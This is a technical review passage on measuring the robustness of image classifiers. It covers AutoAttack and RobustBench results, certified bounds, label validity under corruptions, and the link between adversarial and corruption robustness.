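The numerator is the correct class's output minus the highest output among the wrong classes, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest outputs overall. If the outputs are 8, 5 and 2, and 8 belongs to the correct class, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the outputs by 100 gives −300/600, which is still −0.5, so large outputs can't make the gradient vanish. The version aimed at a particular wrong class has a slightly different denominator.

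AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly after each of the four attacks. The invented example below shows why this matters, using two attacks and five images.

| Invented image | No attack | Attack A | Attack B | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | Right | Wrong | Right | No |
| Teapot | Right | Right | Wrong | No |
| Husky | Right | Right | Right | Yes |
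| Bottle | Right | Wrong | Wrong | No |
| Mug | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No |
| Accuracy | 80% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

An attacker can use A on the bus and B on the teapot, so the correct accuracy figure is 20%. Averaging the two attacks, or reporting only the stronger one, would give 40%. The difference is smaller on real models. For one CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests, accuracy was 29.1% under the best single attack and 26.9% under the combination.

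To save time, AutoAttack runs its attacks one after another and gives each one only the images that the model has classified correctly so far. An image that the model still classifies correctly at the end has gone through about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 random tries.

### Results on published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers on defences. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original paper had used an attack with 180 restarts, which needed much more computation.

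The table shows a few of the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, in per cent. AutoAttack's figures cover the whole test set, but some papers used only part of it.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25 | 68.7 | 36.45 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 89.69 | 62.5 | 59.53 |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
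| Restricted hidden space | 89.16 | 32.32 | 0.28 |

According to the reported figures, adversarial interpolation training beats Mądry and colleagues' older network by more than 20 points, but under AutoAttack it loses by almost eight. Variants of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training mostly dropped only a few points under AutoAttack, so their original evaluations were roughly right.

None of the four attacks is reliable alone. Croce and Hein compared each model's accuracy under each attack with its accuracy under the best attack on that model. The cross-entropy attack overestimated accuracy by up to 89 points, Square Attack by up to 70 and FAB by up to 59. The attack with the new loss never overestimated it by more than 12 points, but on MNIST, Square Attack was usually the strongest of the four.

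### Upper and lower bounds

Like PGD, AutoAttack can miss errors, so its result is only an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy. Certification methods give a lower bound by trying to prove that no permitted change can cause an error. For example, the four-input bus classifier has a score of 0.50, and no change within the budget can lower it by more than 0.08. The score therefore can't fall below 0.42, which is still positive, so the answer stays "bus".

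One approach for deep networks computes a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. If the correct class's lowest possible output is above every other class's highest, the approach certifies the image. The ranges are often too wide. Suppose two units both equal the same input, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a method that treats the two units as independent gets a range from −1 to 1. After many layers, the classes' output ranges can overlap even when no perturbation causes an error.

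Croce and colleagues note that certified bounds often fall far below true robust accuracy, especially for networks trained without the certification method. An image without a certificate may therefore still be safe.

The gap between the two bounds shows how much is still unknown. One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study has a certified accuracy of 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 93.96%. The true worst-case accuracy must lie between these figures, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images remain unsettled. The original paper's attack had left accuracy at 96.38%. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that certified methods could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with large budgets.

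### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Croce and colleagues set the L-infinity budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The leaderboard also ranks models under an L2 budget of 0.5 for the CIFAR sets and, separately, by average accuracy on common corruptions.

The leaderboard's rules exclude the three designs that tend to obfuscate gradients. A model must have gradients that are generally not zero, always give the same output for the same image, and classify an image without solving an optimisation problem first. Its developers must also publish a paper and share the trained network, so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. Developers who don't share it can get a temporary entry, which is marked as unverified.

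AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of models that follow the rules. One CIFAR-10 model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks, which is suspicious because access to gradients should give an attack the advantage. They ran Square Attack again from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy to more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result.

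In a late-2020 copy of the leaderboard for RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, the top CIFAR-10 network has 65.87% robust accuracy and 91.10% clean accuracy. An ordinary network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. By 2021, the leader's robust accuracy was 66.56%. The ImageNet ranking had only six L-infinity models then, compared with 63 for CIFAR-10, so first place on it meant much less.

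These rankings are about five years old and don't describe the best models of 2026. Zimmerli and colleagues call AutoAttack RobustBench's default test. They cite later work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% as models and synthetic training sets grow. That figure appears to be a projected ceiling rather than a score a model has achieved.

### Standard attacks and adaptive attacks

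An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, based on how that defence works. RobustBench argues that such attacks are valuable but slow, and that they can't be standardised. The result depends on the skill and patience of the person running the attack, who is often the defence's own inventor and has little reason to want it to succeed. A standard attack runs the same search on every model, and an outsider can repeat it.

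Adaptive attacks are useful because a standard attack finds only the weaknesses it was built to look for. Once developers know that their model will be tested with AutoAttack, they can choose whatever design does best against it, even without meaning to cheat. The rules that make AutoAttack reliable also exclude some defences from the ranking. But adaptive evaluations can miss weaknesses too. Croce and colleagues cite 2020 work by Tramèr and colleagues, who broke many defences whose inventors had already attempted such evaluations. Both kinds of attack give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, so the best estimate is the lowest accuracy anyone has found, which RobustBench lists next to AutoAttack's result. The project's README, in a copy on Ecosyste.ms, describes the two approaches as complementary, and Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence.

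One drawback of ranking models by their lowest known accuracy is that this figure depends on how many people have tried to break each model. Many researchers have attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network over the years, and by 2021 the results of the two strongest attacks differed by only 0.03 points, so its figure is probably close to the true value. A new defence that only its own team has attacked may have a higher figure partly because fewer people have tried to break it.

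Automation could narrow the gap between the two approaches. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked combination of attacks with one that a program assembles from similar components. But the program doesn't read a defence's code and work out where it is weak, which is most of the labour in an adaptive attack.

Language models might do some of that work. Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* contains logs of attempts by models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Sonnet 3.7 to break individual defences, and marks which succeeded. If such attempts become reliable, a leaderboard could run an adaptive attack on every entry. The attacks would still differ between classifiers, so the maintainers would have to publish the attack code and computing budget with each score.

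## Do the altered images still match their labels?

A corruption or attack exposes a real error only if the altered image still shows the object named in its label. Both kinds of test assume that it does. If heavy fog completely hides a school bus, a wrong answer is little evidence of a flaw in the classifier. If an attack repaints the bus until it looks like a truck, "truck" is the right answer, but the test counts it as an error.

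Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, write the assumption down. Let h*(x) be the correct label of image x. A perturbation δ is adversarial only if x + δ is a valid image, the correct label is unchanged, so that h*(x + δ) = h*(x), and the classifier f gives a different one. Robust accuracy, however, only checks whether

$$f(x+\delta)=h^*(x)$$

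Robust accuracy compares the classifier's answer with the label of the original image. If altering the image has turned a bus into a truck, a classifier that still answers "bus" is wrong but is scored as correct. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore describe robust accuracy as a measure of stability, not correctness.

If a share q of the altered images no longer match their labels, a classifier that always names what an image shows can score at most 1 − q, apart from lucky guesses. These mismatches lower a worst-case score more than an average score. If the bus in a photograph disappears from three of its 75 corrupted versions, the classifier loses 4% of the possible credit for that photograph when the results are averaged. In a worst-case test, it loses all the credit if even one permitted change alters the correct label.

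### Labels that were wrong from the start

Some labels are wrong before anyone alters the image. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet labels are plainly wrong. If that rate holds for the 50,000 validation photographs, about 3,000 have a wrong label. ImageNet-C contains 75 altered copies of each photograph, so about 225,000 of its test images would be mislabelled.

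A classifier that always named the object correctly would then have an error rate of 6% at every severity and an mCE of about 8 instead of 0. This difference hardly matters for ResNet-50, but it does for a network with an mCE near 20. A network trained on ImageNet could still score below 8, because it can learn the labellers' habits and repeat their mistakes.

Wrong training labels don't seem to explain why ordinary networks are fragile. Geirhos and colleagues relabelled all 1.3 million ImageNet images with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the new labels. This network was no more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50.

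### What people recognise in a fifth of a second

Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 human trials are the most direct evidence on whether distorted images keep their labels. Each experiment had three to six observers, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 categories.

In most experiments, an observer saw 160 images at each distortion level, ten per category, so one observer's accuracy at a level is uncertain by up to about eight percentage points. That is precise enough to show a large gap between people and networks but not a small one.

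The distortions included lowering contrast from 100% to as little as 1% and adding uniform noise, which at its strongest turned 44% of the pixels pure black or white. The networks did worse than people on most types of distortion, even though the photographs came from ImageNet's training set and the networks had probably already seen the clean versions.

By 2021, the best models had caught up with people. The later study used the same viewing time and the same 16 categories, with 90 observers, 85,120 trials and 52 models. Twelve of its 17 image sets reused the earlier distortions, and the others included sketches, silhouettes and photographs restyled as paintings. Models overtook people on 12 of the 17 sets, but people stayed ahead on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. On average, Noisy Student, a network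 trained on 300 million images, beat people by a large margin.

The human scores in these trials may therefore understate how well people can recognize the images. Geirhos and colleagues showed each image for only 200 milliseconds to make the comparison fair to networks that process an image in a single pass, and they note that people might do better with more time.

The human scores can also overstate how well altered images still match their ImageNet labels, because choosing among 16 categories is much easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000. An observer who recognises a dog in a blurred photograph is marked correct, but ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and the blur may well have removed the details that separate a Siberian husky from an Alaskan malamute.

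The 2021 study also measured whether people and models fail on the same images, which gives another clue. If the object has vanished from some images, everyone should tend to fail on those. Some agreement is due to chance, however. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of images even if their mistakes are unrelated. With o for the observed agreement and e for the agreement expected by chance, the study's measure, error consistency, is

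$$\kappa=\frac{o-e}{1-e}$$

On the twelve sets where models outperformed people, the gap in error consistency was large, and more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. This suggests that only some of the errors occur because the object is no longer visible. The argument fails when the alteration is severe enough to ruin nearly every image, because people and models then both guess, and their agreement is again no better than chance.

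### Leaving out the severest images

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses ImageNet-C to test methods that edit a network's internal representation of an image, for example to remove the effect of noise. It excludes images at severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. The paper illustrates this with sample images of fog, frost and Gaussian noise but doesn't report a trial with human viewers.

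Other results suggest that this cut is too broad. At severity 5, Ford and colleagues' noise-trained Inception v3 still classified more than half the images correctly under Gaussian noise. Their ordinary Inception v3 did the same in fog but misclassified most low-contrast images. A separate cut-off for each corruption type would keep the usable fog images and could still remove the low-contrast ones if people can't recognise those either.

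Zaigrajew and colleagues aren't ranking classifiers, but a robustness paper that dropped severity 5 would report scores nobody could compare with earlier ones.

### Small changes that alter the label, and large ones that don't

An adversarial image can stop matching its label even within the perturbation budget, which is meant to prevent this. The norm used to set the budget measures only how far the pixel values move, not whether the picture still shows the same thing.

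In a photograph at 5% contrast, one of the settings in the 2018 trials, pixel values span only about 13 of the 256 levels and lie within about 6.4 levels of mid-grey. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 can shift each pixel by up to 8 levels, which is enough to turn them all the same grey and erase the picture. The same budget can't hide a yellow bus in sunlight. Few test photographs are this faint, but a black cat in a dark room may differ from its background by just as little.

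The L2 norm has a similar weakness with small objects. Painting out a distant bird that covers 1% of the pixels changes the image much less in L2 norm than adding faint noise to the whole image, even though only the first change removes the bird.

Raising every pixel value of a mid-toned bus photograph by 40 levels uses five times the 8/255 budget, but it only makes the bus brighter, so the label still fits. Muthukumar and colleagues show four altered versions of a photograph of a rose hip, all at an L-infinity distance of 240/255 from the original. Gaussian noise, motion blur and stronger colours leave a recognisable rose hip. The fourth change turns it into something else, but no L-infinity budget can allow the first three changes and exclude the fourth.

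### Measuring movement towards another class

Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure called projected displacement, which depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. They take photographs from the training set that belong to other classes and ask how far the change moves the image towards any of them. If x̃ is such a photograph and u is the direction from x to x̃, scaled to length 1, the measure is

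$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde{x}}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2}$$

The term ⟨δ, u⟩ is the part of the change that points towards x̃. A score of 1 means the change has gone halfway to a photograph of another class. For ImageNet, the comparison uses 50 photographs from each of the other 999 classes, so each image has nearly 50,000 directions to check.

Suppose the nearest truck photograph is at an L2 distance of 10 from the bus photograph. A change of length 6 straight towards the truck photograph scores 6/5 = 1.2. A change of the same length at an angle of 60 degrees moves 3 units towards it and scores 0.6. A change at a right angle scores 0 for that photograph. Random noise tends to score low because hardly any of it points towards a particular photograph.

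They also prove that no valid change with a score of 1 or less can alter the correct label under an ideal version of the measure, which uses the true boundaries between classes. The practical version has no such guarantee because it uses only the sampled photographs, and the halfway point is a rule of thumb.

To test projected displacement, they applied about 30 corruption types at five severities to 5,000 ImageNet validation images. For changes that do alter the label, they replaced one validation photograph with another of a different class and treated the difference between the two as the perturbation. Any L-infinity limit that excluded these replacements also excluded many corruptions. Projected displacement separated the replacements from most of the corruptions about as well as DreamSim, a neural network tuned on human judgements of similarity.

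This is an easy test, since replacing a whole photograph is the most obvious way to change its label. It shows little about whether the measure would catch a subtle change that turns a husky into a malamute. Muthukumar and colleagues also treat every common corruption as label-preserving, without a human trial in the main experiments. But both their measure and DreamSim gave high scores to severe weather and digital corruptions, which they explain by saying that such corruptions tend to remove most of the signal. If so, some of the images they treated as label-preserving probably no longer matched their labels.

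One of their own examples shows another weakness. A corruption of the background alone scored 1.4, which counts as unsafe, while a corruption of the object itself scored only 0.68. A variant of the measure that uses only the pixels inside the object's outline gave the background corruption 0 and the object corruption 1.78. But the variant needs a good outline, and the program that drew the outlines started from the centre of each picture, where the object may not be.

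They then retested six ImageNet networks from RobustBench at an L-infinity budget of 16/255, four times the leaderboard's usual limit. When they also restricted the attacks by projected displacement, ConvNeXt-L's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%. XCiT-L12's rose from 4% to 17%, and it overtook a network that had scored higher.

The higher accuracies are only weak evidence for Muthukumar and colleagues' view that the restriction removes unsafe changes. They ran AutoAttack and then shrank its perturbations to fit the new limit, so an attack designed for the limit would probably find more errors, as they acknowledge. As printed, their definition also applies the same number, 16/255 or about 0.06, to both limits. A projected displacement of 0.06 is far below the threshold of 1 at which a label is supposed to be in danger, so the restriction would also have removed many harmless changes.

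### How high can robust accuracy go?

Muthukumar and colleagues argue that perfect robust accuracy within a norm budget may be neither achievable nor desirable. They write that progress on RobustBench has levelled off in recent years. They cite two 2024 papers for the view that more data, larger models and more computing power might not close the gap. One of these is *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson and colleagues.

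A projected accuracy ceiling, such as the one near 90% for CIFAR-10, has at least two possible explanations. Training methods may stop improving, or up to a tenth of the attacked images may no longer match their labels. In the second case, the missing ten points are due to a flaw in the test, and no classifier should be expected to gain them.

Showing the attacked images to people can distinguish model errors from images that no longer match their labels. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 attacked images right, and people give the original label to only 20 of the other 30. The attainable score is then at most 90, so the model falls 20 points short, not 30. People should also see the 70 images counted as correct, because the model may have given some of them an original label that no longer fits.

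The ceiling applies only to one perturbation budget and one set of attacked images. An attack can fool a fragile network with a change that nobody would notice. To fool a more robust network, it may have to use the whole budget and make a bus look like a truck, so images that no longer match their labels probably become more common as models become more robust.

### Three ways to check a new test set

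**Timed human trials** are fairly cheap. Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 study took 2.2 seconds per trial and paid observers €10 an hour. At that pace, one observer could see 160 images in each of ImageNet-C's 75 settings in a little over seven hours. Five observers would need about 37 hours in total, which would cost roughly €370 at the same wage, not counting breaks and practice.

The raw accuracy needs a correction for guessing. With 16 categories, people who can't see the object are right one time in 16 on average by guessing. If they recognise a share r of the images and guess the rest, their accuracy is r + (1 − r)/16, so an accuracy of 62.5% means they recognised 60%. Observers should also see clean images, to show how often they err without distortion. They should view the exact files that the models will receive. In the 2018 low-contrast experiment, people scored 2.7 percentage points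 higher on losslessly stored images than on JPEGs.

To check whether a label is still right, a builder should show people the failed images again with no time limit. The 200-millisecond limit makes the comparison with networks fairer, but a label can be right even if someone needs longer to confirm it.

Manual filtering can also catch labels that were wrong from the start. Zaigrajew and colleagues looked through cat and dog images from MetaShift, a dataset that groups photographs by which objects appear together, and found so many wrong labels that they did not use it. But checking all of ImageNet-C at two seconds per image would take one person more than 2,000 hours, so researchers usually check samples and drop whole settings.

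Reviewers who know the label, or who have just seen the clean photograph, will recognize a bus in fog that would hide it from anyone else, so they should name the object before they see either. If they discard every image they find difficult, they will remove some in which the object is still recognizable, which makes the test easier than the conditions it is meant to imitate.

**Training a model on the distortion** shows whether the images still contain usable information. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on the 16 categories. Each network trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion by a large margin. Networks trained on every distortion except one kind of noise got only 11 to 14% of the images with that noise right, close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. A network trained on that noise got more than 70% right, so the images still contained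 information that the other networks hadn't learned to use.

High accuracy in this check doesn't mean that people can see the object. The strongest blur in the 2018 trials, with a standard deviation of 40 pixels, turns a photograph into a few soft patches of colour. A network trained on such images could do better than chance by learning that mostly blue ones tend to be labelled "airplane", although no airplane is visible. If a program blanked out every image and hid the class number in the last digit of one pixel, a trained network could even score 100% without any visible objects.

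Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is gone either, since a better network or longer training might recover it. The LAION-C paper, which introduces a newer corruption set, combined a training check with human trials. If a trained network can classify images that people can't, even with unlimited time, the builder should decide whether to keep them based on the test's purpose. A system that reads satellite images may be expected to use signals that no person can see, so its test could keep such images. If the aim is to find out whether a classifier sees what people see, the builder should remove them.

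## Does robustness to adversarial images go with robustness to corruptions?

Ford and colleagues argue that corruption tests and adversarial attacks both find parts of the same error set E, the set of images that a classifier gets wrong. An attack searches for the point of E nearest to a clean image, while a noise test estimates how much of the space around that image belongs to E. If they are right, a classifier that improves on one test should usually improve on the other. Their own results support this for noise, but for fog and contrast, improving on one test often comes with getting worse on the other, as it does on some other datasets.

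### From an error rate in noise to the nearest error

Take a linear classifier and a clean image that it gets right, at an L2 distance d from the flat boundary where the answer changes. Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a normal random number with standard deviation σ, however many inputs the image has. The classifier errs when this number exceeds d, so its error rate in noise is

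$$\mu=\Pr[\sigma Z>d]=\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Z is a standard normal random number and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for d gives

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

In the earlier example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the distance is about 0.23. The formula doesn't include the number of inputs n, but the typical length of the noise, σ√n, depends on it.

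| Input | Values | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour pixel | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 5.54 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet image, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.23 |

With only three values, the nearest error is farther away than a typical noisy copy.

The formula also gives the maximum error rate in noise for a robust classifier. A linear classifier with no errors within an L2 distance of 0.5, the limit RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, would misclassify fewer than three in ten million noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise of this strength, about 40% of the test images still had an error rate of at least one in a thousand.

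Real networks aren't linear, so the formula was checked on several networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, the noise level σ was chosen so that the network failed on 1% of noisy copies, and PGD was then used to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from the prediction the most, with errors farther away than its performance in noise would suggest.

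A photograph of a panda shows how well the formula can work and how it can fail. With noise at σ = 0.08, the ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, the network would classify about 38% of noisy copies as "indri", but Ford and colleagues don't report whether it did. In their CIFAR-10 example, the predicted distance of 0.081 matches an error rate of 2.1%, not the printed 0.21%, which is probably a misprint.

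### A bound that holds for any classifier

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of this argument to error sets of any shape. Let q be the distribution of noisy copies of an image, μ the share of them that the classifier gets wrong, and ε*_q(E) the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. If μ is below one half, then

$$\epsilon_q^*(E)\le-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

At least half of the noisy copies lie within this distance of an error, and the median distance is largest when the boundary is flat. If the classifier fails on half the copies or more, the median distance is zero. At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the bound is again 0.23, whether the classifier is linear or a deep network.

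The inequality concerns noisy images, not clean ones, so errors in noise don't by themselves prove that a clean photograph has an adversarial example nearby. Suppose a classifier is right about every CIFAR-10-sized image within 5.71 of the clean image and wrong about everything farther away. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies fall outside that limit. A typical copy is 5.54 from the clean image and so only 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. A real network is unlikely to have such an error set. Still, inferring a nearby adversarial example from errors in noise requires a roughly flat boundary, and the evidence for that is experimental.

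Ford and colleagues also compared five networks with the bound, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and 200 steps of PGD on each copy. The median distances to the nearest error found were close to the maximum. But PGD can miss nearby errors, so the true distances may be shorter and farther below the maximum.

### How large the two kinds of change are

For a 224-by-224 colour image, the typical L2 length of Gaussian noise is about 388 times its standard deviation. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (σ = 0.08) therefore has a length of about 31, and the most severe (σ = 0.38) about 147. An attack that shifts every value by 4/255, the most that the usual ImageNet budget allows, has a length of about 6, so even the mildest noise is about five times as long.

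Only about 1/388 of the length of random noise typically points in any one direction. Rusak and colleagues took an ordinary ResNet-50 and scaled up random noise on each image until the network failed. The median length at failure was 39.0. Noise of that length typically moves an image only about 0.10 towards any particular boundary. Their attack with an L2 budget of 0.12 reduced the network's accuracy to 41.1%. Both results are consistent with a boundary about a tenth of a unit from a typical image, roughly as the linear picture predicts.

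This agreement does not hold when a network trains on noise. Rusak and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 against a small second network that learned which pixel noise did the most harm. The median length of Gaussian noise needed to cause an error rose to 136.7. By the same arithmetic, the boundary should now be about 0.35 away, but the attack with a budget of 0.12 still reduced accuracy to 50.1%. The training had made the network robust to most random noise but left it vulnerable in the few directions that an attacker needs.

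### Adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C

If both tests find the same errors, adversarial training should also improve accuracy on corrupted images. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C by comparing an ordinary network, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, and one trained on images with added Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.1. The table gives each network's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

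| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5 | 83.5 | 80.0 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Average of 15 types | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

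The average isn't the standard one, because it leaves out Gaussian noise and frost and includes two of the types meant for validation.

Adversarial training raised average accuracy across the corruptions by almost five points, mostly by improving accuracy on noise. Without the three noise types, its lead over ordinary training shrinks to one point. Ford and colleagues say it helped with blur, but most of that gain comes from frosted glass blur, and accuracy fell slightly on defocus and motion blur.

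Adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on the most severe contrast corruption and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the most severe fog. The adversarially trained network is also about eight points less accurate on clean images, which accounts for the whole gap at the mildest contrast setting but not for the 30-point gap at the most severe. Testing only noise and small attacks would have missed this, so Ford and colleagues recommend testing adversarial defences on a broad set of corruptions.

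### Using noise to check a defence

Ford and colleagues also tested several published ImageNet defences on images with Gaussian noise, including rounding pixel values, compressing the image, and resizing and padding it at random. Other researchers had already shown that these methods only hid the gradients from attackers. None of them improved accuracy on noisy images either.

A noise test doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients can't affect its result. It also takes much less work than designing an attack for each defence. If the defences' inventors had run a noise test, they would have had good reason to doubt their results.

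A defence that attackers have broken can still help against ordinary changes to an image. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar raw outputs for a clean image and its adversarial version. Attackers soon got around it, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with this method changed its prediction 41% less often on Tiny ImageNet-P, the small-image version of their dataset of gradually changing image sequences. Changes among its five highest-ranked classes fell by 40%.

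Rusak and colleagues cite this as a gain on Tiny ImageNet-C, but the published figures are for Tiny ImageNet-P, so they show steadier predictions, not higher accuracy.

### ImageNet gives the opposite result

When Ford and colleagues ran their tests, no suitable adversarially trained ImageNet network was publicly available. Rusak and colleagues later tested two such networks, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152 with extra denoising layers, on ImageNet-C. Both did about ten points worse than ordinary networks of the same family.

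| Corruption | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ResNet-152, ordinary | ResNet-152, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 | 45.1 | 22.1 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 26.8 | 30.8 | 32.8 | 31.7 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
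| All 15 types | 39.2 | 29.1 | 45.0 | 35.0 |

Fog and contrast account for almost half of the ResNet-50's total loss. Without them, it would still be about six points behind.

The ImageNet-C results on noise contradict those on CIFAR-10-C, perhaps because ImageNet-C's noise is much larger relative to the perturbations used in training. On CIFAR-10, a full perturbation of 8/255 has an L2 norm of 1.7, and the mildest Gaussian noise has a norm of 2.2, so the training perturbations are almost as large as the mildest test noise. On ImageNet, the mildest noise has five times the norm of a full 4/255 perturbation. ImageNet-C images are also stored as JPEGs, which complicates the comparison.

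Robustness seems to transfer better from corruptions to adversarial images than the other way around. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise raised its accuracy under a very small L-infinity attack from 18.1% to 28.1%. This is a weak substitute for adversarial training, which gave a ResNet-50 58.5% accuracy under the same attack. But noise training barely reduced clean accuracy and raised the ImageNet-C score, whereas adversarial training lowered that score.

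### Handwritten digits

Mu and Gilmer (2019) built *MNIST-C* by corrupting the MNIST test digits. They started with 31 corruptions and kept 15 that reduced accuracy, looked plausible, left the digit readable and caused different kinds of failure. Seven are adapted from ImageNet-C. The rest include rotation, shifts, zigzag lines drawn over the digit and a filter that leaves only the digit's edges. They checked readability by eye and set one severity for each type.

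An ordinary network averaged 91.2% accuracy, while three adversarially trained networks averaged between 78.9% and 81.1%. These averages include the clean digits as a sixteenth condition. On the fifteen corruptions alone, the ordinary network averaged 90.7%, and the other three averaged between 77.6% and 80.0%.

On brightened digits, the ordinary network was 97.3% accurate, while the adversarially trained networks scored between 10.4% and 44.6%. Guessing among the ten digits would give about 10%. The adversarially trained networks did better on digits passed through an edge filter, scoring about 80% or more compared with 67.2% for the ordinary network.

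In Mu and Gilmer's comparison, the ordinary network had a different architecture from the adversarially trained ones, which could have caused some of the gap. Rusak and colleagues removed this confound by giving an ordinary network the architecture that Mądry and colleagues had used. Adversarial training still lowered accuracy on MNIST-C, from 86.9% to 75.6%. But the adversarially trained network did better in fog, at 63% against 50%. Mu and Gilmer had found it far behind in fog, so part of that difference came from the architecture.

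Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is also an exception to the argument about noise. Ford and colleagues found that its accuracy in Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. This is probably because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and the network learned to treat values below about 0.5 as black and values above it as white. An attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.3 can't push a black pixel over this threshold, but Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of black pixels over it. Brightening the whole image could push the entire background over the threshold.

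This network resists attacks within its L-infinity budget, but it would have failed the noise check that exposed the broken defences. Poor results on noisy images are a reason to examine a defence more closely, but they don't prove that it fails against the attacks it was built for.

### When gains and losses cancel

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They trained ResNet-18s to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. Their robustness score is the accuracy on altered images divided by the accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

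| Alteration | Ordinary | Trained on FGSM | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Shifting the picture | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Average of ten alterations | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Adversarial training clearly affected robustness to common corruptions. Average robustness stayed the same because the gains and losses cancelled out, so it is misleading to call the two kinds of robustness independent.

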